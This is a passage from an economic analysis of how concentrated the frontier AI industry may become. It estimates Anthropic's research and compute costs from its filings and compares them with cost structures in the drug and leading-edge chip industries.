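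This pattern partly fits Sutton's theory, in which firms choose research budgets to match the market they expect. Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so its 2026 spending reflects what it expected in 2025. In the second quarter, revenue grew 144 per cent and compute costs grew 64 per cent. In the third quarter, revenue grew 47 per cent and compute costs grew 77 per cent. Spending seems to follow sales with a delay, but a chip shortage would produce a similar delay, and these figures aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

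### Separating research from serving customers

Anthropic reports compute as a single line, which mixes the fixed cost of developing models with the variable cost of running them for customers. The S-1 does not give the number of tokens its models processed or the cost per token. Anthropic also does not disclose how much of the capacity it has ordered is in use.

Epoch AI has estimated how Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, divide their spending. The Chinese figures are more reliable because both companies published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026, while the Anthropic figures are based on press reports from late 2025. Amounts are in millions of dollars, with shares of total expenses in brackets.

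| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | included in staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

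R&D compute is the largest identified cost at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. For every dollar of inference compute, Anthropic spent $1.50 on R&D compute, MiniMax $3.70 and Z.ai about $20. We would expect Anthropic's ratio to be the lowest if R&D is mostly a fixed cost, because Anthropic had far more customers to serve.

The S-1 allows a rough check on the Anthropic column. Subtracting revenue for the first nine months of 2025 from the full-year figure leaves $2.0 billion for the last quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned a little under 70 cents per dollar of compute in that quarter, which implies that it spent about $3 billion on compute. Adding the $4.4 billion from the first nine months gives about $7.4 billion, close to Epoch AI's $6.8 billion. The split between research and inference is less certain, because Epoch AI worked out inference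 from a reported gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) of 40 per cent.

### A worked example

Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 can be turned into the two ratios that matter for market structure, with three assumptions:

1. All $4.1 billion of R&D compute was research, and none of the $2.7 billion of inference compute was.
2. Half of the $2.9 billion for staff and other costs was also research.
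3. Only inference compute varied with sales.

Research spending was then $5.55 billion (4.1 + 1.45), or 123 per cent of revenue. Fixed costs were $7.0 billion (4.1 + 2.9) and variable costs were $2.7 billion, a ratio of 2.6 to 1.

Changing the second assumption moves research spending to between 91 and 156 per cent of revenue. The ratio of fixed to variable costs depends on the third assumption, and would fall to about 1.8 to 1 if a quarter of staff and other costs rose with sales.

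The same method needs more guesswork for 2026. Anthropic's gross margin must have risen above 40 per cent if compute is the main cost of serving customers. At 40 per cent, serving them would have cost $19.9 billion in the first nine months, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill.

If research took the same share of compute in the third quarter as in 2025, about 60 per cent, it would have cost $5.9 billion, or 35 per cent of revenue. If it took only 30 per cent, because so much capacity went to customers, it would have cost 17 per cent of revenue. Counting all staff costs as research adds ten percentage points, for a total of 27 to 45 per cent of revenue. Fixed costs, excluding the donation charge, would then be 1.2 to 2.9 times variable costs.

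In the square-root model, each of N equal firms has 1/N of its revenue left to cover its sunk costs. A firm that spends 27 per cent of its revenue on them fits a market of 3.7 firms, and one that spends 45 per cent fits a market of 2.2. These estimates are shaky because they rest on one company in one quarter and a guess about how it uses its chips. They are probably also too low as long as sales keep growing, because research done in 2026 produces models that Anthropic will sell in 2027. At the 2025 figure of 123 per cent, the formula gives fewer than one firm, which shows only that Anthropic was spending for a much larger market than it had.

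### Why one training run understates the cost

Much of the public discussion of AI costs has been about the price of a single training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $40 million, spreading the price of the chips over their working life. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* used cloud rental prices and got $78 million. Cottier and colleagues also found that the cost of the largest runs had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. Even a perfect estimate of this kind would leave out most of what a developer spends.

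The largest expense left out of the cost of a final training run is the experiments that come before it, including the many that fail. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $2 billion on inference, and that only a minority of the R&D compute went to final runs of released models. If Anthropic's largest run in 2025 cost $500 million, a figure chosen for illustration, it would account for 12 per cent of the company's R&D compute spending that year and 5 per cent of its total expenses.

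A follower that learns from published research or new recruits can skip many failed experiments, so its total cost will be closer to that of the final training run. The lowest reported training costs usually come from such followers, and these figures are a poor guide to what it originally cost to find the method.

A frontier developer has to start work on its next model while the current one is still earning, and because it books compute so far ahead, it may already be paying for the model after that. A developer that could afford only one training run would have a competitive model for only a few months. Anthropic's customers also expect to pay less over time. Price cuts on new versions, together with contractual discounts, lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

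### Which costs are sunk

Money spent on research compute is a sunk cost. The developer could license an old model, but newer models are often cheaper as well as better, so buyers would have little reason to pay much for it. What the researchers learned may be worth more, but the company can't sell it and loses part of it when they leave.

Chips are different, because the same chip can train a model one week and answer customers' requests the next. If a research project fails, the developer loses the chip time it has already used but can use the rest of its capacity for other work. Anthropic also owns few chips. Its capital expenditures were only $482 million in the first half of 2026, because it mostly pays other companies to use their data centres.

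Anthropic can get out of some contracts for rented compute more easily than others. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that SpaceX supplies Anthropic with compute for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore committed to about $3.75 billion on that deal, though the remaining payments come to many times that. Tully found that about 70 per cent by value of the $630 billion of major compute deals in the October filing were non-cancellable.

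By the November amendment, Anthropic's commitments had reached $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. About $213.8 billion of that could still be terminated or depended on conditions such as a partner obtaining finance, according to the Chinese business press article *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). Anthropic might pass on some of the rest to other developers, but like the owner of Pindyck's steel mill, it would struggle to do so in a slump.

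A developer that signs long contracts gets cheaper compute but takes on a large sunk commitment, while one that rents for short periods can leave easily but pays significantly more. In the third quarter, Anthropic had to pay the higher price for about half of its compute. A newcomer without the credit to sign long contracts would have to pay it for all of its compute.

Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases aircraft and has to pay for them whether or not the seats are full. This makes inference compute hard to classify as a fixed or variable cost. It rises with sales over several years, but Anthropic has already contracted for most of what it will use in a given year, so an extra customer costs almost nothing until the capacity is full. In a downturn, developers with spare capacity would therefore have a strong incentive to cut prices, and the theory predicts that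 the fewest firms survive under that kind of price competition.

Anthropic is also beginning to lease equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, a chip designer. Accountants treat these leases more like investments and spread their cost over time, so Anthropic's future operating expenses won't be strictly comparable with those in the table. If Anthropic stopped paying and the leased chips had lost their value, lenders and suppliers would share the loss. According to capefearadvisors, one financing vehicle borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt.

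Future salaries, by contrast, are fixed but not sunk in Pindyck's sense.

### What a newcomer would have to spend

Company accounts record what surviving firms chose to spend, which may be much more than they needed to. If research budgets are endogenous, Anthropic's costs partly reflect its ambitions and its ability to raise money. It would probably have spent less if its rivals had.

At the rates in Epoch AI's table, the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax were spending about $366 million and $189 million a year on R&D compute. Anthropic spent 11 times as much as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax. Z.ai's total expenses were running at about $620 million a year, which is a reasonable estimate of what it cost to be a serious follower in 2025, but not of what it cost to lead. Followers' costs have probably risen since then.

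Matching Anthropic would cost far more. Its third-quarter operating expenses, excluding the donation charge and the estimated cost of serving customers, were between $8.6 billion and $11.6 billion, or about $35 billion to $46 billion at an annual rate. A more focused rival could spend less on sales and administration. It might also need less research, but nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of Anthropic's research was essential.

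Anthropic reached the frontier with much less of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion. Customers paid most of its bills, and its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026. A newcomer starting now would need its investors to cover almost the whole cost until it had a model good enough to attract customers, in a market where the leaders' spending was still growing three- or fourfold a year.

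## Case history: the drug industry

Most drug research fails, and drug companies pay for the failures as well as the successes. According to *2025 Pharma Statistics* (Hall, 2026), the 46 largest spent $201 billion on R&D in 2025, and the top 20 spent 21.3 per cent of their sales on it. In the square-root model, a market where firms spend that share of revenue on sunk costs has 4.7 firms.

The real drug industry is far less concentrated than that. Eli Lilly, the largest company, has 5.3 per cent of world sales, and the four largest have 19.8 per cent. Hall gives shares only for the top 20 companies, so the HHI can be placed only within a range, from 261 to 298. That is equivalent to 34 to 38 firms of equal size.

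### What a new drug costs

Estimates of the average cost of a new drug range from $944 million to $2.8 billion in 2019 prices (Simoens and Huys, 2021, *R&D Costs of New Medicines*). Researchers start with what companies spend directly on a drug and add the cost of drugs that fail. Most then add the cost of capital, which is what investors could have earned elsewhere. At 10.5 per cent a year, $100 million spent ten years before a drug goes on sale counts as $271 million.

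The best-known estimate of the cost of developing a drug is from DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*. They surveyed ten companies about 106 drugs they had developed themselves and first tested in people between 1995 and 2007. The average cost per approved drug, including failures, was $1,395 million, or $2,558 million with the cost of capital added, in 2013 dollars. The survey was confidential, so outsiders can't check it, and drug companies partly fund the Tufts University centre behind it.

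*Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) used public company filings instead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 355 new drugs between 2009 and 2018, and the filings gave R&D spending for 63 of them. Including failures and the cost of capital, the mean cost per drug was $1,559 million and the median $1,142 million, in 2018 dollars. These figures include a 2022 correction. The original ones ($1.3 billion and $985 million) still appear in places such as LSE's announcement of the study.

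Differences between the two teams' samples explain some of the gap. Half of the companies that DiMasi and colleagues surveyed were among the world's ten largest. Large companies often don't report spending drug by drug, so the other team's 63 drugs came mostly from smaller companies, which may run leaner operations. The cost of capital doesn't explain the gap, because both teams used 10.5 per cent.

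The teams also assumed different success rates. DiMasi and colleagues estimated that 11.8 per cent of drugs entering human trials win approval, while Wouters and colleagues used 13.8 per cent. When the Wouters team tried another published rate, 9.6 per cent, its mean cost estimate rose to $2,060 million.

The biggest reason the estimates differ seems to be how they treat research before human trials. DiMasi and colleagues inferred its cost from company-wide budgets, at 42.9 per cent of their total. Wouters and colleagues counted what companies reported for each drug, and the median share was 9.6 per cent among the 19 drugs with direct data. When they applied the 42.9 per cent share to all their drugs, their mean rose to $2,601 million, close to the DiMasi estimate of $2.8 billion in 2018 dollars. That probably overcorrects, because the price a company pays for a drug already covers its early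 research. Leaving purchased drugs out of the adjustment gives a mean of $2,123 million.

Love (2016), in *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*, objects that DiMasi and colleagues had no project-level data on early research. Better data might not solve the problem, since much laboratory work doesn't belong to any one drug.

Two newer studies give lower averages. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of an average drug from contract prices for clinical trials. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) divides companies' R&D spending by the months that patients spent in their trials, then applies the resulting cost per patient-month to 38 drugs approved in 2019.

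| Study | Cost data | Cost of capital | Mean with failures | Mean with failures and capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | Company survey | 10.5% | $1,395m | $2,558m |
| Wouters and colleagues | Company filings | 10.5% | $1,032m | $1,559m |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Trial contracts | 11% | $516m | $879m |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | R&D per patient-month | 8.1% | not given | $1,310m |

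The median cost per drug in the study by Mulcahy and colleagues was only $708 million, and removing two unusually expensive drugs cut the mean by about a quarter. The median matters more to a start-up with one drug, but a large company has to cover the mean because it will also own some of the expensive drugs.

Dividing the R&D spending of the 46 largest companies by the 50 new drugs the FDA approved in 2025 gives $4 billion per approval, before any cost of capital. This is a cruder estimate than those in the studies, and higher than any of them. Part of the money went on new uses for old drugs, and some of the approved drugs came from companies outside the 46. Still, the figure suggests that studies of single drugs leave out much of what it costs to run a drug company, just as the price of one training run leaves out much of what it costs to be a frontier AI developer.

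### How failures multiply the cost

Human trials have three phases. Phase I tests safety, usually in no more than 100 volunteers. Phase II tests whether the drug works and at what dose, in up to a few hundred patients. Phase III checks the result in up to several thousand. The table shows the progress of 100 drugs through the trials, based on the costs and success rates from DiMasi and colleagues.

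| Phase | Drugs entering | Cost per drug | Cost for all drugs | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 | $25m | $2.5bn | $214m |
| II | 59.5 | $59m | $3.5bn | $295m |
| III | 21.1 | $255m | $5.4bn | $456m |
| Total | | $339m | $11.4bn | $965m |

About 12 of the 100 drugs win approval. Testing each of those cost $339 million, but companies have to recover $965 million per approved drug, 2.8 times as much. The multiplier is largest for the cheapest trials, because companies run 8.5 phase I programmes for every approval but only 1.8 phase III programmes. Adding $430 million for research before human trials gives the $1,395 million in the earlier table, and the cost of capital raises that to $2,558 million. The $339 million spent on the approved drug's own trials is 13 per cent of the final figure.

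Success rates have fallen since then. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that between 2014 and 2023, 47 per cent of drugs passed phase I, 28 per cent passed phase II, 55 per cent passed phase III and 92 per cent of those submitted to regulators won approval. Together, these rates imply that 6.7 per cent of drugs entering trials win approval. If each trial cost the same as before, trials would now cost about $1.3 billion per approved drug, including the trials of drugs that failed, which is a third more. The increase is limited because most of the extra failures come before the expensive phase III trials.

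Norstella attributes the decline to harder diseases and to crowding. When many companies pursue the same idea, they drop drugs that are unlikely to be the first or the best. Competition in the drug industry therefore often ends a project without putting the company out of business, but an AI developer with one flagship model lacks that protection.

### Many markets with few sellers

A cancer patient can't switch to a diabetes drug just because it is cheaper. According to the health data company IQVIA (2026), cancer, immune disease and diabetes together make up 43 per cent of world drug sales, and each covers many separate conditions.

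The largest group of close substitutes may be the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, which had sales of $75.8 billion in 2025. That is 6 per cent of the world drug market, so h, the share of sales in an industry's largest segment, is about 0.06. With the α of 0.2 from the earlier hypothetical example, Sutton's theory implies only that the largest drug company must have at least 1.2 per cent of sales. Eli Lilly's share is more than four times that. If all cancer drugs counted as one market, h would be about 0.2 and the minimum would be 4 per cent, still below Lilly's share.

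Concentration within the GLP-1 class looks much closer to the square-root model's prediction. Lilly's Mounjaro/Zepbound has 48 per cent of sales and Novo Nordisk's Ozempic/Wegovy has 41 per cent, so the HHI is at least about 4,000, equivalent to at most about 2.5 equal firms. The drug industry therefore produces duopolies, but only within individual classes.

India's drug market follows the same pattern. Mehta, Farooqui and Selvaraj (2016), in *A Critical Analysis of Concentration and Competition in the Indian Pharmaceutical Market*, found an HHI of 227 for the whole market of 534 companies. When they treated each of 2,583 formulations as its own market, 86 per cent were highly concentrated (an HHI above 2,500). Those formulations made up only 48 per cent of sales, because popular drugs attract more sellers.

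Separate markets also limit what a company gains by outspending its rivals. Lilly rose from ninth to first in the world in one year because of its GLP-1 drug, but that did not help it sell cancer drugs. The largest company had a 5.5 per cent share in 2015, and a different company was largest in 2025, with 5.3 per cent. Over the same decade, mergers and growth raised the combined share of the 15 largest companies from 53 to 60 per cent.

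Research that carries over between diseases may lead to more concentration. *Assessing concentration in the monoclonal antibody innovation market* reports that the four largest patent holders have about 50 per cent of patents on antibody drugs, compared with 12 per cent for chemical drugs. Companies can adapt antibodies to many diseases, which makes them a little more like a general AI model than chemical drugs are. Antibodies are also newer and harder to make, so their adaptability may not be the only reason for the higher concentration.

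### Patents and the small companies that invent drugs

A patent lasts 20 years, but trials take up much of that time. In the DiMasi study, the average drug took 10.7 years from first synthesis to approval, so a company that files its patent at synthesis has about nine years of protected sales. Extensions in Europe and elsewhere can add to that.

The patent stops rivals from copying the drug but not from treating the same disease with a different one. Of the 355 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018, 64 per cent were not the first of their kind. Lilly overtook Novo Nordisk this way. But a rival with a different molecule has to run its own trials, so it pays roughly what the leader paid.

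Patents also let small companies sell their inventions, because a buyer who has seen the data still can't make the drug without permission. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Expanding Options for Emerging Biopharma in the U.S.* (2025), small companies invented 65 per cent of the new drugs launched between 2020 and 2024, up from 44 per cent in 2005–2009. It counts companies as small if they spend less than $200 million a year on R&D and earn less than $500 million.

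Drug trials are paid for in stages, so a small company can begin developing a drug without funding all of them. Phases I and II cost about $84 million per drug, a quarter of the full cost of the trials. A small company can raise that much, show that its drug seems to work, and then license it to a large company for an upfront fee, milestone payments and a share of sales. The large company then runs phase III, since it has the money and can run trials at lower cost. Mulcahy and colleagues found that the 20 largest companies spent 27 per cent less per patient-month than others.

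Over a decade, 176 small companies launched 197 new drugs in the United States. Larger companies later bought 58 of them, 21 of the others licensed their drugs out and carried on with other projects, and 69 kept their drugs. The industry therefore has far more inventors than sellers, and counting only the large companies understates how many organisations can produce a new drug.

### When the patent expires

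While a drug is under patent, its maker can charge whatever patients and insurers will pay. Once the patent expires, other companies can sell generic copies. They only have to show that the copy behaves like the original in the body, so they avoid the large trials and most of the sunk cost. In the Cournot model, a pill that costs 10 cents to make would sell for 20 cents with two sellers, 12.5 cents with five and about 11 cents with ten.

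The number of generic sellers depends on the size of the market. For about three decades until 2005, India granted no patents on medicines themselves, so companies there could freely copy older drugs. In the data from Mehta and colleagues, 65 companies sold the blood-pressure drug telmisartan, which had sales of $65 million a year, while four sold valsartan, a similar drug with sales of $3.5 million.

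Even with 65 sellers, telmisartan had an HHI of 1,310, making its market as concentrated as one with fewer than eight equal firms, so some brands kept a large advantage. *Decreasing utilization and increasing prices of brand-name oral contraceptive pills* describes American companies that raised the prices of their branded pills while losing customers to generics. The study suggests that many patients, doctors and pharmacists consider generics inferior. A brand's owner can lose most of its market and still do well from the customers who stay.

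### How frontier AI differs

An AI developer can patent a particular technique, but not the general ability to write code or answer questions, so it is protected only until a follower catches up. Z.ai caught up in cybersecurity within six or seven months, whereas a drug has about nine years of protection. Followers also spend much less than leaders, and they can arrive while the leader is still paying for development.

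*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes a possible future, "Generic AI", in which training costs fall sharply, more companies catch up, and models become as cheap and interchangeable as drugs after their patents expire. The comparison works well for abilities that are a year old but less well for the frontier. Generic makers rely on other companies to invent new drugs, and those companies have years of protected sales to pay for the work. If AI followers took most of the market within months, fewer developers could afford to develop frontier models.

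AI is also much closer to a single market than the drug industry is. The best-selling drug makes up 3 per cent of drug sales, while one general model can serve programmers, students and lawyers. If h is close to 1, the same α of 0.2 gives a floor of 20 per cent instead of 1.2 per cent. The drug industry's 34 to 38 equal firms are a bad forecast for general models, and the two or three firms in the GLP-1 class are a better one. If AI splits into specialised models for biology, law or robotics that general models can't match, the whole drug industry is the better comparison.

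It is also harder for small AI companies to sell their inventions to large ones. Without a patent, a start-up that explains its method to a buyer may have given it away. Large companies can instead hire the start-up's staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection, which leaves little of the start-up behind, whereas a drug company can sell one invention and start on the next.

The last difference is that drugs need regulatory approval, whereas American and European law do not require a developer to prove in trials that a general model works before selling it. Regulators approve 92 per cent of the drugs submitted to them, so the main barrier is the cost of the evidence they require. Phase III trials alone cost $255 million per drug. Approval also helps small companies, because doctors can trust an approved drug from a company they have never heard of. An unknown AI developer has to earn that trust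 through benchmarks and reputation.

A requirement of this kind would affect AI developers unevenly. A trial costing $255 million would add less than 1 per cent to the $35 billion to $46 billion that Anthropic spends a year on everything other than serving customers, but about 40 per cent to Z.ai's 2025 expenses. Unless the cost depended on the developer's size, a rule modelled on drug approval would push out followers well before it seriously affected the leaders.

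## Case history: the chip industry

Drug companies can survive expensive research partly because they sell in many separate markets. Makers of leading-edge logic chips, the processors that run computers and phones, compete much more directly to make the smallest and fastest circuits, and most have stopped trying.

Chip manufacturing advances in generations, each named after a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). WikiChip's wiki entry *Technology Node* lists the companies able to make each generation. The table below omits GlobalFoundries at 7 nm because the company cancelled that process before selling it.

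| Generation | Year | Companies | Went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | 27 | Atmel, Rohm, Sanyo and others |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 19 | Sony, Infineon, Freescale and others |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 14 | none |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 14 | Fujitsu, Texas Instruments, Toshiba, Renesas |
| 32/28 nm | 2009–10 | 10 | Panasonic, STMicroelectronics, HLMC |
| 22/20 nm | 2012 | 6 | IBM |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 6 | GlobalFoundries, UMC |
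| 10 nm | 2016 | 3 | none |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 4 | none |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 4 | SMIC, so far |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 3 | none |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 3 | none |

The remaining three are TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, a 2021 article, found a similar fall, from 25 companies in 2002–03 to four in 2014–16. WikiChip's count for 14 nm is higher because it includes UMC of Taiwan and SMIC of China, which probably reached that generation after the leaders.

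The names of chip generations are only a rough guide. Intel's 10 nm process is roughly equivalent to the 7 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung (Wong and Plummer, 2023).

Counting three companies also understates how concentrated the industry is. The analysts Patel and Koch (2024) wrote in *Clash of the Foundries* that TSMC made every noteworthy leading-edge design, including Intel's own. TSMC took 69.9 per cent of the revenue from making chips for other companies in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The trailing edge foundry roadmap examined*. That share alone puts the HHI at about 4,900, roughly the level of a market split between two equal firms.

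### Why companies stopped

IBM lost $700 million on its two main chip factories in 2013 and 2014. It then paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them, according to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The factories therefore had a negative resale price, whereas Pindyck's steel mill had a low but positive one.

GlobalFoundries began in 2009 as the factories of the chip designer AMD and also bought Chartered, a Singaporean manufacturer. Even with the factories of three companies, it stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018 because it decided the likely returns didn't justify the risk.

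Chipmakers that stopped developing smaller circuits stayed in business. GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC had combined revenue of about $24 billion in 2025, much of it from chips for cars, power supplies and industrial equipment that don't need the smallest circuits. But this business is less attractive. EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* compares manufacturers' revenue per wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. Between 2014 and 2019, revenue per wafer rose 13 per cent at TSMC and fell 2 per cent at GlobalFoundries, 14 per cent at UMC and 19 per cent at SMIC.

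### The cost of a factory

A leading chip factory cost about $4 million around 1970, or $31 million in 2024 dollars, according to a SemiWiki article. In 2017, the US chip industry's trade association put the cost of a next-generation factory at about $7 billion. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimates $20 billion for a 3 nm factory and $28 billion for a 2 nm one, according to *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* in Tom's Hardware.

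Going from $4 million to $28 billion in about 55 years means doubling every 4.3 years. This is close to Rock's law, the rule of thumb that a factory's cost doubles every four years. Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, credited it to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). The cost of the largest AI training runs has risen far faster, at a rate that would multiply it 33-fold in four years.

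A factory this expensive has to be full. The IBS estimate is for a factory that processes 50,000 wafers a month, or three million over five years. Recovering the $28 billion in that time would add about $9,300 to the cost of each wafer, a little under a third of the $30,000 that IBS expects a 2 nm wafer to sell for. If the factory were half empty, it would add $18,700. At $30,000 a wafer, a full factory would sell $18 billion of wafers a year, so the combined revenue of GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC equals the sales of only one and a third such factories.

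*From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from ICLE, a legal and economic research centre that opposes antitrust action against chipmakers, reports that TSMC usually invests 40 to 60 per cent of its revenue in factories, equipment and R&D. If all of that spending were sunk, the square-root model would predict 1.7 to 2.5 firms. Part of the money pays for growth, so this estimate is probably too low, as it was for Anthropic.

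### Working chips and ASML's machines

A new process produces many defective chips at first. Engineers raise the yield, the share of chips that work, by running wafers, tracing defects to particular steps and adjusting those steps.

Suppose a $30,000 wafer holds 60 large chips. If 80 per cent work, each good chip costs $625, and if 40 per cent work, each costs $1,250. The manufacturer with more orders gets more practice, so its yield (the share of chips that work) improves faster and it can win still more orders. Patel and Koch wrote that Samsung had suffered from poor yields since its 7 nm process, although it had plenty of money and used the same kind of machines as TSMC. User data gives AI developers only a weaker version of this feedback loop.

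Very few companies make the machines that print circuits on chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. This light has a very short wavelength, so the machines can print finer patterns than older ones. A factory needs them to make chips at 5 nm or below, according to the OECD's *The chip landscape*. ASML's newest EUV model costs more than $400 million.

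Knowing when and how to use ASML's EUV machines does more to explain why so few companies make leading-edge chips than ASML's monopoly on them, because ASML sells to any customer that governments allow. Intel decided to make its 10 nm chips without EUV, by printing each layer in several passes on older equipment. TSMC and Samsung adopted EUV, and by 2020 Intel had lost a technical lead it had held for decades. ICLE considers Intel's choice reasonable given what Intel knew then, so even the industry's richest and most experienced company could fall behind through one reasonable decision.

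### A forecast of monopoly

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* attributes the fall in the number of chipmakers to fixed costs that grew 13 per cent a year while chip sales grew 5 per cent. Under the square-root formula, those rates would have cut 25 firms to about 15 in 13 years. The number actually fell to four, so other factors must also have pushed companies out. Yield learning probably contributed, by favouring the manufacturer with the most orders. Companies could also stop making chips but still sell them, which is harder in most industries.

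The same article projected that leading-edge manufacturing would support only one company sometime between 2026 and 2032. It presented this as proof that the trends could not continue, and predicted that chipmakers would release new generations more slowly. In 2026, three companies are still competing and the 2 nm generation has arrived. *Capacity geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry*, by the market research firm Yole Group, describes all three as racing to introduce it.

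Demand grew faster than the projection assumed. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* argues that the industry would have hit a much harder limit if AI had not made buyers willing to pay far more for the best chips. Anyone who projects AI training costs forward while assuming modest growth in AI revenue could make the same mistake.

### How chip design stayed open

Until the 1980s, companies such as Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments designed their own chips and made them in their own factories. An engineer with an idea for a new chip couldn't easily start a company, because the company would have needed a factory too.

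TSMC was founded in 1987 as a foundry, a contract manufacturer of chips that other companies design. It began with older, less profitable technology and took more than a decade to get close to the leaders, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. Because its many customers' orders rose and fell at different times, it could keep its factories busier than a company making only its own chips.

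The split between chip designers and foundries depends on a standard way of passing work between them. A foundry gives designers a process design kit, a set of files describing what its factory can make, so that they can design and test a chip without knowing how the factory works. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that designers create each chip for one manufacturing process.

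ICLE says thousands of specialised design companies appeared where there had been only dozens. Nvidia, Qualcomm and Broadcom grew as companies of this kind. The 2021 article put the cost of creating a specialised chip on leading-edge technology at about $80 million in 2018, roughly a ninetieth of the $7 billion cost of a factory.

Chip designers can change foundries, but switching is expensive. Apple used both Samsung and TSMC for a time, then moved entirely to TSMC because its engineers found managing both so difficult. That gave TSMC a secure customer, but TSMC had taken a large risk by borrowing $7 billion to help pay for a $9 billion factory that could meet half of Apple's original order.

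### Could AI split the same way?

Anthropic has already done this in part, since it rents most of its compute. It has also avoided Apple's dependence on one supplier by using both Google's chips and SpaceX's computing capacity.

Renting compute lowers the cost of entering AI much less than foundries lowered the cost of entering chip design. A chip designer pays for most of its wafers when it has chips to sell, so a foundry turns the cost of the factory into a cost that rises with sales. An AI developer that rents its compute still has to pay for research compute, its largest cost, before it has a product. A chip designer in the same position would have to fill a large part of TSMC's factory with experiments before selling anything.

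Some owners of compute also compete with their customers. Apple left Samsung partly because Samsung made phones too and, in the account ICLE quotes, had used its knowledge of Apple's technology to copy parts of the iPhone. TSMC doesn't sell chips of its own design, so its customers have less reason to fear this. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out compute while developing their own AI models. In a shortage, they could favour their own models over their customers', although they earn a lot from those customers.

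Frontier developers may themselves come to resemble foundries, with thousands of companies building products on their models. Like chip designers, those companies need little capital. This would keep AI products varied and competitive, but it would not increase the number of organisations that can train a frontier model.

### Governments as investors

Governments have spent heavily to get companies into leading-edge chipmaking or keep them there. These companies include Intel, Japan's Rapidus and China's SMIC, which started from very different positions.

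By late 2025, the US government had become a shareholder in Intel, and Intel was warning that it might abandon its planned 14A process if it couldn't find a major customer. Intel had also cancelled factories in three countries, and it then ran out of capacity (James, 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*).

In November 2026, Intel announced its first outside customer for 18A, its newest process in production. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) calls this a milestone the company had chased for years. In December, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026) reported that some customers were considering buying shares in Intel to secure future capacity. Government support may have helped persuade customers that Intel would survive. The shortage of advanced chips probably helped too, and the timing doesn't show how much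 each contributed.

Rapidus is trying to enter the industry as a new company. Its government funding had reached 2.6 trillion yen (about $16.5 billion) by June 2026, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). That is well short of the $28 billion IBS estimate for one full-size 2 nm factory. The company had raised 424.95 billion yen in total by selling shares, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026), including 250 billion from the government. Private investors had therefore put in about 175 billion yen, roughly a fifteenth of the 2.6 trillion yen in government funding.

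The Japanese industry ministry now plans to invest another 400 billion yen in Rapidus by fiscal 2029, partly so that banks will be more willing to lend (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus*, 2026). Rapidus has used public money to produce a 2 nm prototype with EUV machines, and it aims to begin mass production in fiscal 2027. But as of July 2026, it had no committed customer for large volumes (James, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, 2026), and it needs such orders to fill a factory and raise its yield.

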